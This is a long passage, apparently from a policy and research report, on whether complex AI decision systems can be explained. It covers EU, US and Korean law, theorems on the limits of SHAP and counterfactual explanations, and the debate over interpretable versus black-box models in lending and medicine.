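Courts and regulators have considered whether a company can refuse to explain a decision because the system behind it is too complicated. The best-known European case concerns a person affected by a decision rather than a deployer. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the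 logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian courts found that the agency had not provided it. The agency had told the customer that her credit standing was very good, even though its actual profile of her had led to the refusal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that complexity does not relieve a company of the duty to explain. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her personal data it had used. It also had to explain why the score it had shown her differed from the one behind the refusal. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she would not find either one concise and intelligible. If the agency wanted to protect trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would decide how much the customer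 could see.

The ruling was consistent with earlier guidance from European data protection regulators that "complexity is no excuse", quoted in Mondaq's *What Constitutes Meaningful Information About Automated Decision-Making*. Biltgen, a judge at the Court, had also warned in a speech, *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (2024), that complex and opaque technologies require more and more blind trust from both the people who use them and the people they affect.

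The judgment shows that a law can require an explanation that ordinary people can understand, whatever the system, but not that a good explanation exists for every system. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Like the loan applicant with the savings plan, she could then be misled by a correct counterfactual explanation. A company could therefore satisfy the Court while the customer and its own staff still had a poor idea of how the model behaves.

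American credit law has taken a similar approach, but its federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), has since retreated. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the specific reasons for refusing credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that this duty still applied when lenders used algorithms too complex for them to identify the reasons. Lenders were responsible even if another company supplied the model, according to *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a summary by the consultancy FedFin. A bank using such a model has to get enough information from its supplier to state the reasons correctly, so the applicants' right also puts pressure on suppliers to be transparent with deployers.

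The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending*, it also withdrew other guidance documents that day, many of which interpreted the same statute and its implementing regulation. On its *Rules & Policy* page, the CFPB describes such withdrawals as part of an agenda to reduce the burden on companies. The statute still requires American lenders to give specific reasons. But applicants can no longer cite a current agency statement that a complicated algorithm is no defence, and may have to persuade a court instead.

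### A test based on what the clinician can review

American rules on medical software take the user into account more explicitly than Article 13 does. Under a 2016 statute, software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration reissued on 29 January 2026, sets out how the agency interprets them:

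- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as those from a heart monitor.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace their judgement.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

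The fourth criterion resembles Article 13, but failing it has different consequences. Software that clinicians can't review is still lawful, but it counts as a medical device, so the FDA can require the manufacturer to show that it is safe and effective. This is one way to resolve the dilemma in the objection, because a system that no user can interpret is subject to FDA oversight instead of a standard it can't meet.

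The American test also depends on how much time the clinician has, so its result can change even when the model's complexity and the doctor's skill stay the same. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall for industry, officials discussed software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from their weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against this software if it meets the other criteria. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would fail the fourth criterion. A tool that recommends treatment for chronic back pain may pass, while one for acute back pain after an accident fails. The officials explained that people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they have no time to consider anything else.

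The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's 2026 revision moved the point about urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, but still did not define when a decision is "time critical". The revised guidance also recommends that developers present the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available, to avoid overloading clinicians. According to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, the FDA expected a detailed description of the algorithm's logic in 2022, but now accepts a description of the developer's "general approach". Medmarc considers this less detailed requirement easier for developers who use machine learning to meet.

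This test distinguishes only crudely between levels of skill. The FDA's definition of a health professional includes physicians, practical nurses, dentists and technologists, who differ greatly in how well they could review a recommendation about cancer treatment. Software for patients does not qualify for the exemption. Under the first criterion, software that reads X-rays remains a medical device even if radiologists can check every one of its findings against the image.

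### A limit of technical feasibility

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows for differences in complexity. Its Article 34 covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in medical care, hiring and lending. Businesses have to plan and provide explanations of a system's final result, the main criteria used to reach it and the data used in training, but only as far as technically feasible.

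The limit means that a company never has to provide an explanation that nobody knows how to produce. But it also gives companies an incentive to choose models that are harder to understand, because they then have to explain less. A bank that uses a scorecard can explain every point and so has to, while a bank that uses a neural network may be able to argue that a full explanation isn't feasible. The Court of Justice refused to allow this result in the Austrian case.

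This problem is more serious if feasibility is judged by the model a company has already chosen, because an opaque model then reduces what the company must explain. If feasibility is judged instead by the models the company could have used for the same task, a bank that could have used a scorecard could not use its model's opacity as an excuse.

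## Can explanations tell a deployer how a complex model behaves?

A provider can add a post-hoc explanation method to a black-box model, so that each credit score or risk estimate comes with a list of feature contributions or a counterfactual. Staff tend to use these explanations to guess how the model would treat other cases. For example, a loan officer who sees that a missed payment lowered one applicant's score will expect missed payments to lower other scores too. That guess is often safe with a simple model, but *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a complex model it can be wrong even when the software has computed the explanation correctly.

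### How SHAP divides up an output

The feature attribution method SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a prize among the members of a team according to what each contributed. The inputs are the team, and the prize is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. For a case $x$ with $d$ inputs, the contribution of input $j$ is

$$\Phi_j(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup\{j\},x)-v(J,x)\bigr)$$

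Here $J$ is a set of inputs without $j$, and $|J|$ is its size. The term $v(J,x)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $J$ keep their values from this case and the others vary as they do in a reference dataset. The expression in brackets is the change in that average from adding $j$ to $J$. The fraction weights these changes so that $\Phi_j$ is their average over all orders of adding the inputs.

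With two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula for the first input becomes

$$\Phi_1=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr)+\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr)$$

Suppose a lender is considering two models, f and g, which score applicants from 0 to 1 using two yes/no facts. The first input is 1 if the applicant's account is more than five years old, and the second is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment. The inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

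Model f outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Model g starts at 0.5. It adds 0.25 for an old account or subtracts 0.25 for a new one, then adds 0.25 for a clean record or subtracts 0.25 for a missed payment.

| Applicant | Inputs | Score from f | Score from g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old account, clean record | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Old account, missed payment | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| New account, clean record | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
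| New account, missed payment | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The applicant in the top row scores 1 under both models. Model f's average output is 0.5, both overall and among people with old accounts, so the first input doesn't change the average if it is added first. If it is added second, it raises the average from 0.5 to 1. Its contribution is the mean of 0 and 0.5, which is 0.25. Under model g, the first input raises the average from 0.5 to 0.75 if it is added first and from 0.75 to 1 if it is added second, so its contribution is again 0.25. The second input also contributes 0.25 under both models.

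The loan officer therefore sees the same explanation, 0.25 for the old account and 0.25 for the clean record, whichever model the lender bought. But an applicant with neither advantage scores 0 under g and 1 under f. If the lender bought f, the officer could easily conclude from the explanation, wrongly, that such an applicant would score badly.

The explanation does exclude some models. The contributions add up to 0.5, so the model's average output must be 0.5. They are also equal, so the applicants in the two middle rows must have the same score, $a$. The score in the bottom row must then be $1-2a$. Since $a$ can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the bottom score can be anything from 0 to 1, so the officer can't work out from the explanation how the model would score the applicant in that row.

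Model f is simple enough to describe completely in one sentence, but SHAP does not convey that description. SHAP has to give each input a separate number, while f's output depends on how the two inputs combine.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues measure an explanation by the models it eliminates. The recipient starts with background knowledge, for instance that the model is a decision tree with at most five levels of questions. This knowledge defines a class of possible models, $\mathcal{F}$. The prediction for one case eliminates every model in the class that would have given a different output, leaving the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation then eliminates every remaining model whose explanation would have been different, leaving the smaller set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

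Eliminating a model or two is not enough. Imagine drawing a random sample $S$ of other cases and listing every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that it makes the list shorter:

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

Informativeness is a very low bar. The SHAP explanation in the lending example meets it, because it implies that the two middle scores are equal, but it doesn't answer the loan officer's question. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient. An uninformative explanation is worse, because it rules out no combination of scores for any finite set of other cases the officer cares about.

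An explanation can be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, and still be uninformative. For example, a program that explained a score of 0.7 by repeating "0.7" would be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't show how the model computed the score.

The main theorems cover four common kinds of explanation, including gradients and anchors. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each input changes very slightly. An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies, such as "income above 30,000 and no missed payments", together with the rule's precision, which is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same result.

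| Explanation | Uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A smooth function, even one with a cap on its steepness, or a polynomial of any degree | A known limit on how fast the steepness itself can change, or on the polynomial's degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A known limit on depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | A known limit on depth, or an anchor with precision of exactly 100% |
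| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A known limit on depth; a known limit on how fast the output can change, if the provider also reports the counterfactual's score; or a guarantee that no closer input changes the result |

The proofs share the idea that one can give a smooth function any gradient at one applicant's data without changing the scores of any finite number of other applicants. None of the others will have exactly the same data, so one can confine the change to a region around the first applicant that is too small to contain any of them.

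SHAP is harder to fool in this way because it uses outputs far from the case being explained. But it depends only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with that case, such as the same income to the last decimal place. Randomly chosen cases will share none. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each of these cases, give any output inside the boxes, and adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same, all without changing the SHAP values.

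Counterfactuals look more concrete because they name a specific input that gets a different result. A weak counterfactual establishes the result only for that input. If the provider can guarantee that the counterfactual is the nearest one, the recipient also knows that every input closer to the original case gets the original result. In practice, according to Günther and colleagues, the software searches for a nearby input by trial and error and doesn't guarantee that it has found the nearest one.

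The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). So without a limit on the model's complexity, a bank that stored every applicant's SHAP values for a year still couldn't rule out any behaviour with certainty.

### How well the assumptions fit real models

Lenders only use trees of limited depth, but the theorems depend on what the recipient knows, so they still apply to a loan officer who has never been told how deep the trees go. Knowing the limit may not help much either. In the proof for SHAP, the explanation starts to restrict the model only once the other cases have used up all of the tree's endpoints. A tree with 6 levels has at most 64 endpoints, but one with 30 can have more than a billion. Many credit models use gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. A hundred trees of depth 6 can be equivalent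 to one tree 600 levels deep, so knowing the depth limit of such a model is of little use.

Other assumptions make the theorems less relevant to practice. One is that every model in the class is possible, including jagged ones that no ordinary training process would produce. Günther and colleagues leave open whether a recipient could dismiss such models for being improbable. The SHAP theorem also requires inputs that vary continuously, such as income. When every input has only a few fixed values, as in the lending example, SHAP is informative in the formal sense. The theorems prove that the explanation alone can't guarantee a conclusion about other cases, but not that most conclusions people draw about ordinary credit models are false.

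The results concern tables of data and explanations of single outputs, so they don't cover a heat map on an X-ray. Researchers have often found that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers look like noise, while those of classifiers trained to resist small disturbances make sense to people. The gradient theorem would predict this difference, but nobody has yet extended the theorem to images.

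*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reached a related conclusion earlier, with an assumption that real models meet more easily. Its theorem covers attribution methods, including SHAP, in which the contributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. For any "moderately rich" class of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy, such a method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, even in ordinary tasks such as finding out how the model responds to small changes near a given case, whether it relies on an irrelevant input, or what an applicant could do to get a better result.

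The theorem means that nobody can rely on SHAP for such questions without knowing more about the model, though SHAP may still be useful for some neural networks and questions. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the lending example, a single run on an applicant with a new account and a missed payment would distinguish f from g. This is easy with a credit model if the supplier's software lets staff enter hypothetical applicants. It is much harder with X-rays, because a hospital can't readily produce an image of the same child with slightly denser bones.

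### Rankings of correlated inputs

Explanations of overall behaviour often take the form of a ranking, with the most important input at the top. Many inputs overlap, as income and debt-to-income ratio do, and a model can get much the same information from either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such inputs can have all of these properties:

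- It is faithful, meaning that it puts one input above another whenever the model in question gives the first a larger attribution.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when the developer retrains the model.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties.

The four-line proof assumes that training sometimes produces a model that relies more on income and sometimes one that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income, and a stable ranking must then put income first for every model. But that ranking is not faithful to a model that relies more on the debt ratio. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the proof.

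The argument therefore depends on the assumption that retraining can reverse the order of correlated inputs. Caraker and colleagues tested this by training gradient-boosted models 20 times on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated inputs changed places in more than a tenth of the models. The figure was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more. A bank that has already removed overlapping inputs from its model would probably see fewer reversals than occurred in these benchmark datasets.

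Correlated inputs cause the problem only when they are about equally important. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, the "worst perimeter" and "worst area" of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and any two retrained models had a 48% chance of ranking them differently. The chance was only 2% for two other measurements with a correlation of 0.82 but unequal importance. A dataset of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lender, had three correlated groups of inputs but no unstable pairs. Age and length of credit history, for example, were strongly correlated, but age contributed three times as much.

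Unstable rankings matter most when a deployer has to give reasons. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications, five overlapping kinds of income and 25 retrained models, 43% of the refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. Salary and bonus changed places most often. Two American applicants with identical data could therefore receive letters giving different reasons if one applied before a routine update and the other after it.

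Even under the theorem, a model keeps the same ranking until someone retrains it, as Caraker and colleagues say. This weakens their claim that using SHAP to check a model for hidden discrimination is like tossing a coin. If a postcode and an income bracket overlap, two auditors who each train their own copy of the model may well disagree about which one it relies on. But if both examine the copy the bank actually uses, they will get the same ranking. The theorem has no bearing on whether that ranking answers their question about discrimination.

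The proposed remedy is to train many models, average their attributions, and report a tie when two inputs can't be separated. On artificial data, averaging 25 models brought reversals below 1%. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, averages of 25 models still disagreed roughly 30% of the time. The average also mostly describes models that had no part in the decision, whereas the refused applicant wants to know why one particular model refused them. Such an average might not satisfy the Court of Justice's ruling in the Austrian credit case, which requires companies to describe the procedure and principles they actually applied.

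Caraker and colleagues also argue that Article 13 requires providers to disclose unstable rankings, as a known and foreseeable circumstance that may create risks. They cite the Article's point on accuracy, but the next point covers risks, and a ranking can be unstable without the model's outputs becoming less accurate. A provider that recommends using the ranking to justify refusals would have more to disclose than one that offers it only to technicians.

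### Different methods give different answers

The available methods can disagree in practice, which makes theorems about what could happen more relevant. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) applied four attribution methods to a gradient-boosted model's income prediction for one person. One version of SHAP gave a large contribution to the first of the 12 inputs, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, ranked the ninth input highest.

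One reasonable defence of the methods is that they measure different things. SHAP compares a case with a reference population, while LIME, another popular method, measures how the output changes for similar cases. Bordt and colleagues accept this and think it supports their point, because a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, so nobody can show that one explanation is more correct than the others. Researchers can rule out methods that ignore the model, but many plausible ones remain. A loan officer who sees one explanation doesn't know that a different software setting would have produced another.

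The same paper varied other choices one at a time:

- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each.
- **The counterfactual.** On a German credit dataset, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of those that worked for a gradient-boosted model also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision.
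- **The reference data.** In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing a person with their own group or with everybody moved almost the whole attribution from one input to the other.

Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy and another on the same data with random labels, so that it learned nothing about cancer. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. A doctor who judged the system by whether its explanations looked sensible could have accepted either classifier.

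Later work has not resolved the disagreement. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krishna and colleagues among the evidence that methods tend to give widely different results, and a 2026 study by Hwang and colleagues on the instability of SHAP. Günther and colleagues attribute these failures to using short explanations to describe arbitrarily complex models, and doubt that a better algorithm would remove them. Bordt and von Luxburg worked on both this paper and the 2022 paper, so the two are not entirely independent.

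### What an interested provider can do

This freedom is harmless if the person choosing the explanation wants it to be as helpful as possible. Bordt and colleagues call such situations cooperative. Their examples include developers looking for faults in their own model and a company building a skin-cancer system with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial situation, the two sides want different things. For example, a bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that the applicant can't contest. It can choose the method, the settings, the reference data and even the model so that the explanation leaves out anything embarrassing. An outside examiner would find it hard to object because each choice would look defensible on its own.

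Their argument treats the provider and the deployer as one party facing the applicant. But the interests of provider and deployer can also conflict, though less sharply. The provider of a hiring tool wants the small firm to renew its contract, and an explanation that lists experience and qualifications is better for business than one that lists gaps in employment. The firm's owner cannot know whether the provider tried several explanation methods before choosing the one in the product.

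A dishonest provider can also design a model so that the explanation method gives misleading results. Methods such as SHAP mix the values of one case with those of others, which produces combinations that never occur in reality, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account. The provider can change the model's outputs for these combinations without affecting any real applicant. In principle, a model could discriminate against real applicants but give unbiased outputs for the artificial cases that the explanation method tests.

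Overlapping inputs make this easier because they leave more combinations that never occur. Günther and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where two inputs always have the same value in real data, SHAP can be uninformative even for quite simple models. The explanation depends on the model's outputs for impossible combinations, and those outputs can vary freely.

Researchers demonstrated working attacks on SHAP and LIME in 2020 and on counterfactual explanations in 2021. Günther and colleagues cite later studies, including Sharma and colleagues (2024), who describe how a developer could search for a model whose explanations always look harmless, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), who find that explanations are hard to audit after the fact. A deployer therefore can't take a reassuring explanation as proof that a model is sound, although these studies don't show how often commercial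 providers cheat.

An independent examiner could check the explanations as a safeguard, but would need to run the model on cases of their own choosing. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with that much access would do better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates for men and women on an independent dataset. They concede that researchers don't yet know which legally relevant properties such tests can establish.

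### Uses that survive

Under these theorems, providers can still make an explanation more dependable in several ways. A provider could state how deep its trees are, report a counterfactual's score as well as its result, or guarantee that no smaller change would have altered the decision. It could also state how far from the case the gradient stays roughly the same. Günther and colleagues prove that this is enough to make the gradient informative for smooth models with limited steepness. Providers could report such facts on the explanation cards that they propose, and a simpler model would make some of these facts unnecessary. None of the theorems directly covers the reasons that a language model writes for its own answers.

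It is unclear how many deployers could use this extra information. A statistician at a bank would know how to use a limit on how fast a score can change. The owner of a small firm would need somebody to translate it into a statement such as "this explanation holds for candidates with up to two years more or less experience". A provider would have to check that statement before making it.

Bordt and colleagues and Günther and colleagues agree that explanations remain useful for debugging and exploring data, because a specialist can treat an explanation as a hint and check it. Neither paper tests how well explanations work for these purposes. Suppose SHAP gives a surprisingly large contribution to the day of the week a person applied for a loan. The bank's model-validation team can change the day for a thousand past applicants, run the model again and count how many decisions change. If none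 do, the team has lost little time. If many do, it has found a fault, and SHAP's theoretical weaknesses don't undermine that finding because the evidence comes from the reruns.

A loan officer can do something similar on a smaller scale. If the explanation attributes most of a low score to income, the officer might check the income figure and find it three years out of date. The officer can then rerun the model with the current figure to see whether the error mattered. This works only if the software allows it and the officer has the time, and it won't reveal errors in inputs to which the explanation gives little weight.

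## Would requiring simpler models solve the problem?

A deployer who can read the model does not need a post-hoc explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should therefore use readable models for high-stakes decisions, and would seldom lose much accuracy by doing so. How much they lose depends on the type of data. Experiments also cast doubt on whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works.

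### How to read a scorecard or an additive model

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, presents a five-line scorecard for the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. The other three lines each add a point based on previous arrests. An algorithm chose the lines and points from data, with points restricted to whole numbers and a penalty for each extra line.

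| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone with no previous arrests has a risk of 50% if released at age 22, 26.9% at 30 and 11.9% at 45. A judge can also see what the card leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime.

Scorecards are a special case of generalised additive models, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains. These models give each input a curve instead of a fixed number of points. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the model is

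$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a baseline and $f_j(x_j)$ is the height of the curve for input $j$ at this person's value. Suppose a bank predicts default with a baseline of −2.0 and two curves. The savings curve is at +0.8 for savings of 1,000, falls to −0.3 at 10,000 and stays flat after that. One missed payment adds 0.5. An applicant with 1,000 in savings and one missed payment has a total of −0.7, which is a default risk of 33%. With 10,000 in savings the total would be −1.8 and the risk 14%.

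The curve is flat above $10,000, so the loan officer knows that saving more than that would neither help nor harm. The applicant with $4,000 in the bank could not learn this from her counterfactual explanation.

A purely additive model can't reproduce model f from the SHAP example, where the effect of an old account depends on whether the applicant has missed a payment. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model built from many small trees, can include a separate term for a pair of inputs, which would be enough for f. But a statistician might need an afternoon to read a model with thirty curves and ten such terms, and a loan officer has only a few minutes.

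### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because the explanation could then replace the model. If the explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, the user can't tell whether the case at hand is one of the other 10%. The argument applies more to explanations that imitate the model than to SHAP values, which software can compute exactly.

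Black boxes also make it hard to account for facts the model doesn't use. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and many may not know they need to. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake.

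An algorithm called CORELS used Florida data to produce a much simpler alternative to COMPAS. The resulting model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. In Broward County, these three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin adds that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner didn't keep it secret. In that case, the remedy would be disclosure rather than a simpler model.

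Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by reading the models' results, finding faults in the data and starting again. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. A readable additive model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on the contest data.

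Accurate simple models may be common because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. The larger that set of models is, the more likely it is to include one simple enough to read. Rudin presents this as a conjecture. It gives developers a reason to look for a readable model but doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

Rudin suggests that lawmakers could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Rudin concedes that readable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies find it harder to profit from a model that anyone can copy.

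### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful inputs, such as income and missed payments. Since 2018, however, opaque models for such data have improved. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and rated them with the Elo system from chess. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win on about 91% of datasets.

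| Model | Can people read it? | Elo rating | Expected wins against the explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes | 919 | 10% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes, with effort | 1292 | – |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1532 | 80% |
| Leading neural network | No | 1569 | 83% |

The ratings measure how often a model wins but not by how much, so a model that always won by a tiny margin would still rank far ahead.

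Models pre-trained for tables have since widened the gap. Developers train a neural network once on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A bank can then give it past loans with their outcomes and get predictions for new applicants without further training. According to *TabTune* (2025), such models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the pre-trained model TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for boosted trees, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.047 for the difference. Pre-trained models also lead the TabArena results in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), with a top rating of 1957, while linear models remain far behind.

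These models are black boxes, though *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some interpretable structure inside them. *TabTune* reports that TabPFN's probabilities are closer to the true frequencies than those of tree ensembles. This may make TabPFN easier to use, since a bank could more safely take a score of 0.2 to mean that one in five such borrowers will default.

Many deployers would still lose no accuracy by choosing a readable model. In an analysis of nearly 100 classification datasets described in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, a readable model could replace a black box without losing accuracy on almost 70%. Readable neural networks may narrow the gap on some of the rest. One of these, *XNNTab* (2025), matched boosted trees on two datasets and fell slightly short on three. But developers can't tell in advance which readable method to use. In *Interpretable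 ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions.

The size of the loss also depends on how one measures it. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained models to pick out 25% of students for tutoring and 25% of houses for tax inspection. On both tasks, the best black box was right about 89% of the time and the best readable model about 88%. Among the students the models ranked highest, the two were equally accurate. Among the highest-ranked houses, 85% of the black box's choices were correct, compared with 78% for the readable model. A tax office that can inspect only a quarter of the houses would care about that difference, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

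Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing on its own and a scorecard of pixels would be useless. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin, who helped develop these networks, reports that they are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. The comparisons are part of the model's computation, so they are faithful. But a deep network still determines what counts as similar, and a person can't read that computation. A radiologist could see that the system matched a shadow to an earlier fracture without knowing why the two scored as similar.

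Developers can extract facts from text and put them in a table. The New York data included free-text repair tickets, and the most accurate models in that project were short and had meaningful inputs. Extracting facts works when developers know which ones matter, but it discards the rest of the text's content, which is often what they wanted a language model to use.

### When tested accuracy matters more

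In medicine, a small loss of accuracy can lead to deaths. Several authors have suggested that insisting on interpretability there may be a "lethal prejudice", according to *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022), which defends interpretability against the charge.

One argument against requiring simpler models is that medicine already relies on treatments doctors don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood, but they use both because they work. By contrast, surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials proved them wrong. On this view, a hospital should demand good evidence that a system performs well at a specific task, use it only for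 that task, and not give up accuracy for an explanation of how it works. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites Watson and colleagues, who likewise argue that doctors must use whatever gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

Reading a model can also mislead, because its weights show associations and not causes. In a well-known case, a model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients because hospitals had been sending those with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Supporters of readable models say that doctors need to be able to find and correct such patterns. Opponents reply that the prediction was right for patients who get the usual care, and that using it to decide who needs that care would be the mistake. However, testing the model's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed this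 danger, because the predictions were right. Somebody had to notice the pattern, which is easier in a readable model.

Human judgement is opaque too. A radiologist may be unable to say what made an image look suspicious, and any reasons given afterwards may be rationalisations. The usual reply is that institutions can hold people to account. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* stresses that accountability requires more than information, because others must be able to question and challenge the reasoning behind a decision. A hospital can ask the radiologist about a particular image, present contrary evidence and insist on retraining. It can't do the same with a network, but it can question the doctor who relied on it and the company that sold it. The reply therefore supports keeping a responsible person involved more than it supports banning opaque models. Blackman, reviewing the medical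 debate in 2025, similarly found a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Hatherley and colleagues add that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. This preference matters because patients don't benefit from an accurate system that their doctors ignore.

### Do people understand simple models better?

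The case for readable models assumes that people who can see how a model works will use it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four preregistered experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two inputs or eight, and they saw either the weight of each input or only the final prediction. All the versions were linear regressions with almost identical predictions, so only the presentation differed.

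In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have helped, since it was more accurate than the participants.

The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, which made its price estimate far too high. Participants who could see that figure stayed closer to the inflated estimate than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

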